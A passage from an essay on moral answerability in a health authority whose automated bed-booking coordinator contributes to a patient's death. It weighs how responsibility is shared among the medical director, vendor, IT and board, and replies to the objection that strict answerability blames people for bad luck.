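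| Inspection | The same mistake had happened three times that month, and nobody had read the log | The head of the quality office |

The duty manager is not in the table because she does not answer for a fact missing from her screen. If the coordinator had shown her the closure notice and she had ignored it, she would answer for her own decision. This distinction protects her from being blamed for the coordinator's omission, provided that investigators can see what was on the screen.

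In practice, the boundaries of responsibility are less clear. If the log was unreadable, the vendor answers for the inspection failure. If the authority's own IT department built the gateway and the gateway should have blocked the booking, the head of IT also has to explain. If the medical director asked the board for access to closure notices and the board refused, she lacked the opportunity on which Kiener's argument depends, so the chair of the board should answer. Baum and colleagues' account of a single principal does not settle such cases.

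Several people may be answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues argue that holding the vendor more responsible does not make the director less so. Each owes a full answer. This avoids a gap in responsibility, but the family could still have to go from one office to another, so the authority should decide in advance who meets them first. The medical director is the obvious choice, since the draft mandate already names her as the coordinator's owner. The contract should require the vendor to give her its logs and its explanation within a fixed time.

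### The charge of blaming people for bad luck

Suppose two health authorities use identical mandates with equal care. In one region but not the other, a dialysis unit breaks down four minutes after the coordinator has reserved a bed, and the patient dies. Both medical directors did the same things, but only the one whose patient died has to face a grieving family. Strict answerability seems to hold her responsible for bad luck.

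Baum and colleagues reply that she owes an answer but does not necessarily deserve blame. If she can justify or excuse what she did, nobody should blame her. They accept that luck still matters, because events may or may not expose a gap in somebody's agenda, but they regard some exposure to luck as part of holding a role. A surgeon whose patient dies despite a faultless operation also speaks to the family, and few people would call that unfair.

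The reply is sound in principle, but it is harder to apply when the process of answering can harm the person who answers. A director who spends six months before an inquiry may lose her reputation even if the inquiry clears her. She may also say less if she expects others to use her answers against her. Some institutions therefore separate obtaining an explanation from punishing those responsible. In the Robodebt investigation, the National Anti-Corruption Commission noted that key admissions and statements were not admissible in criminal proceedings. This rule makes it easier to obtain an explanation but harder to punish anyone. That is reasonable after an honest mistake, but victims may find it too generous to officials who intentionally misled others.

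The health authority could reduce the role of luck by asking for explanations before anybody is hurt. It could require both medical directors to tell patients' representatives every year how their coordinators would handle a breakdown, a late report or a wrong record. The second director would then also have to explain why her coordinator, after reserving a bed, does not check again that the dialysis unit is still open.
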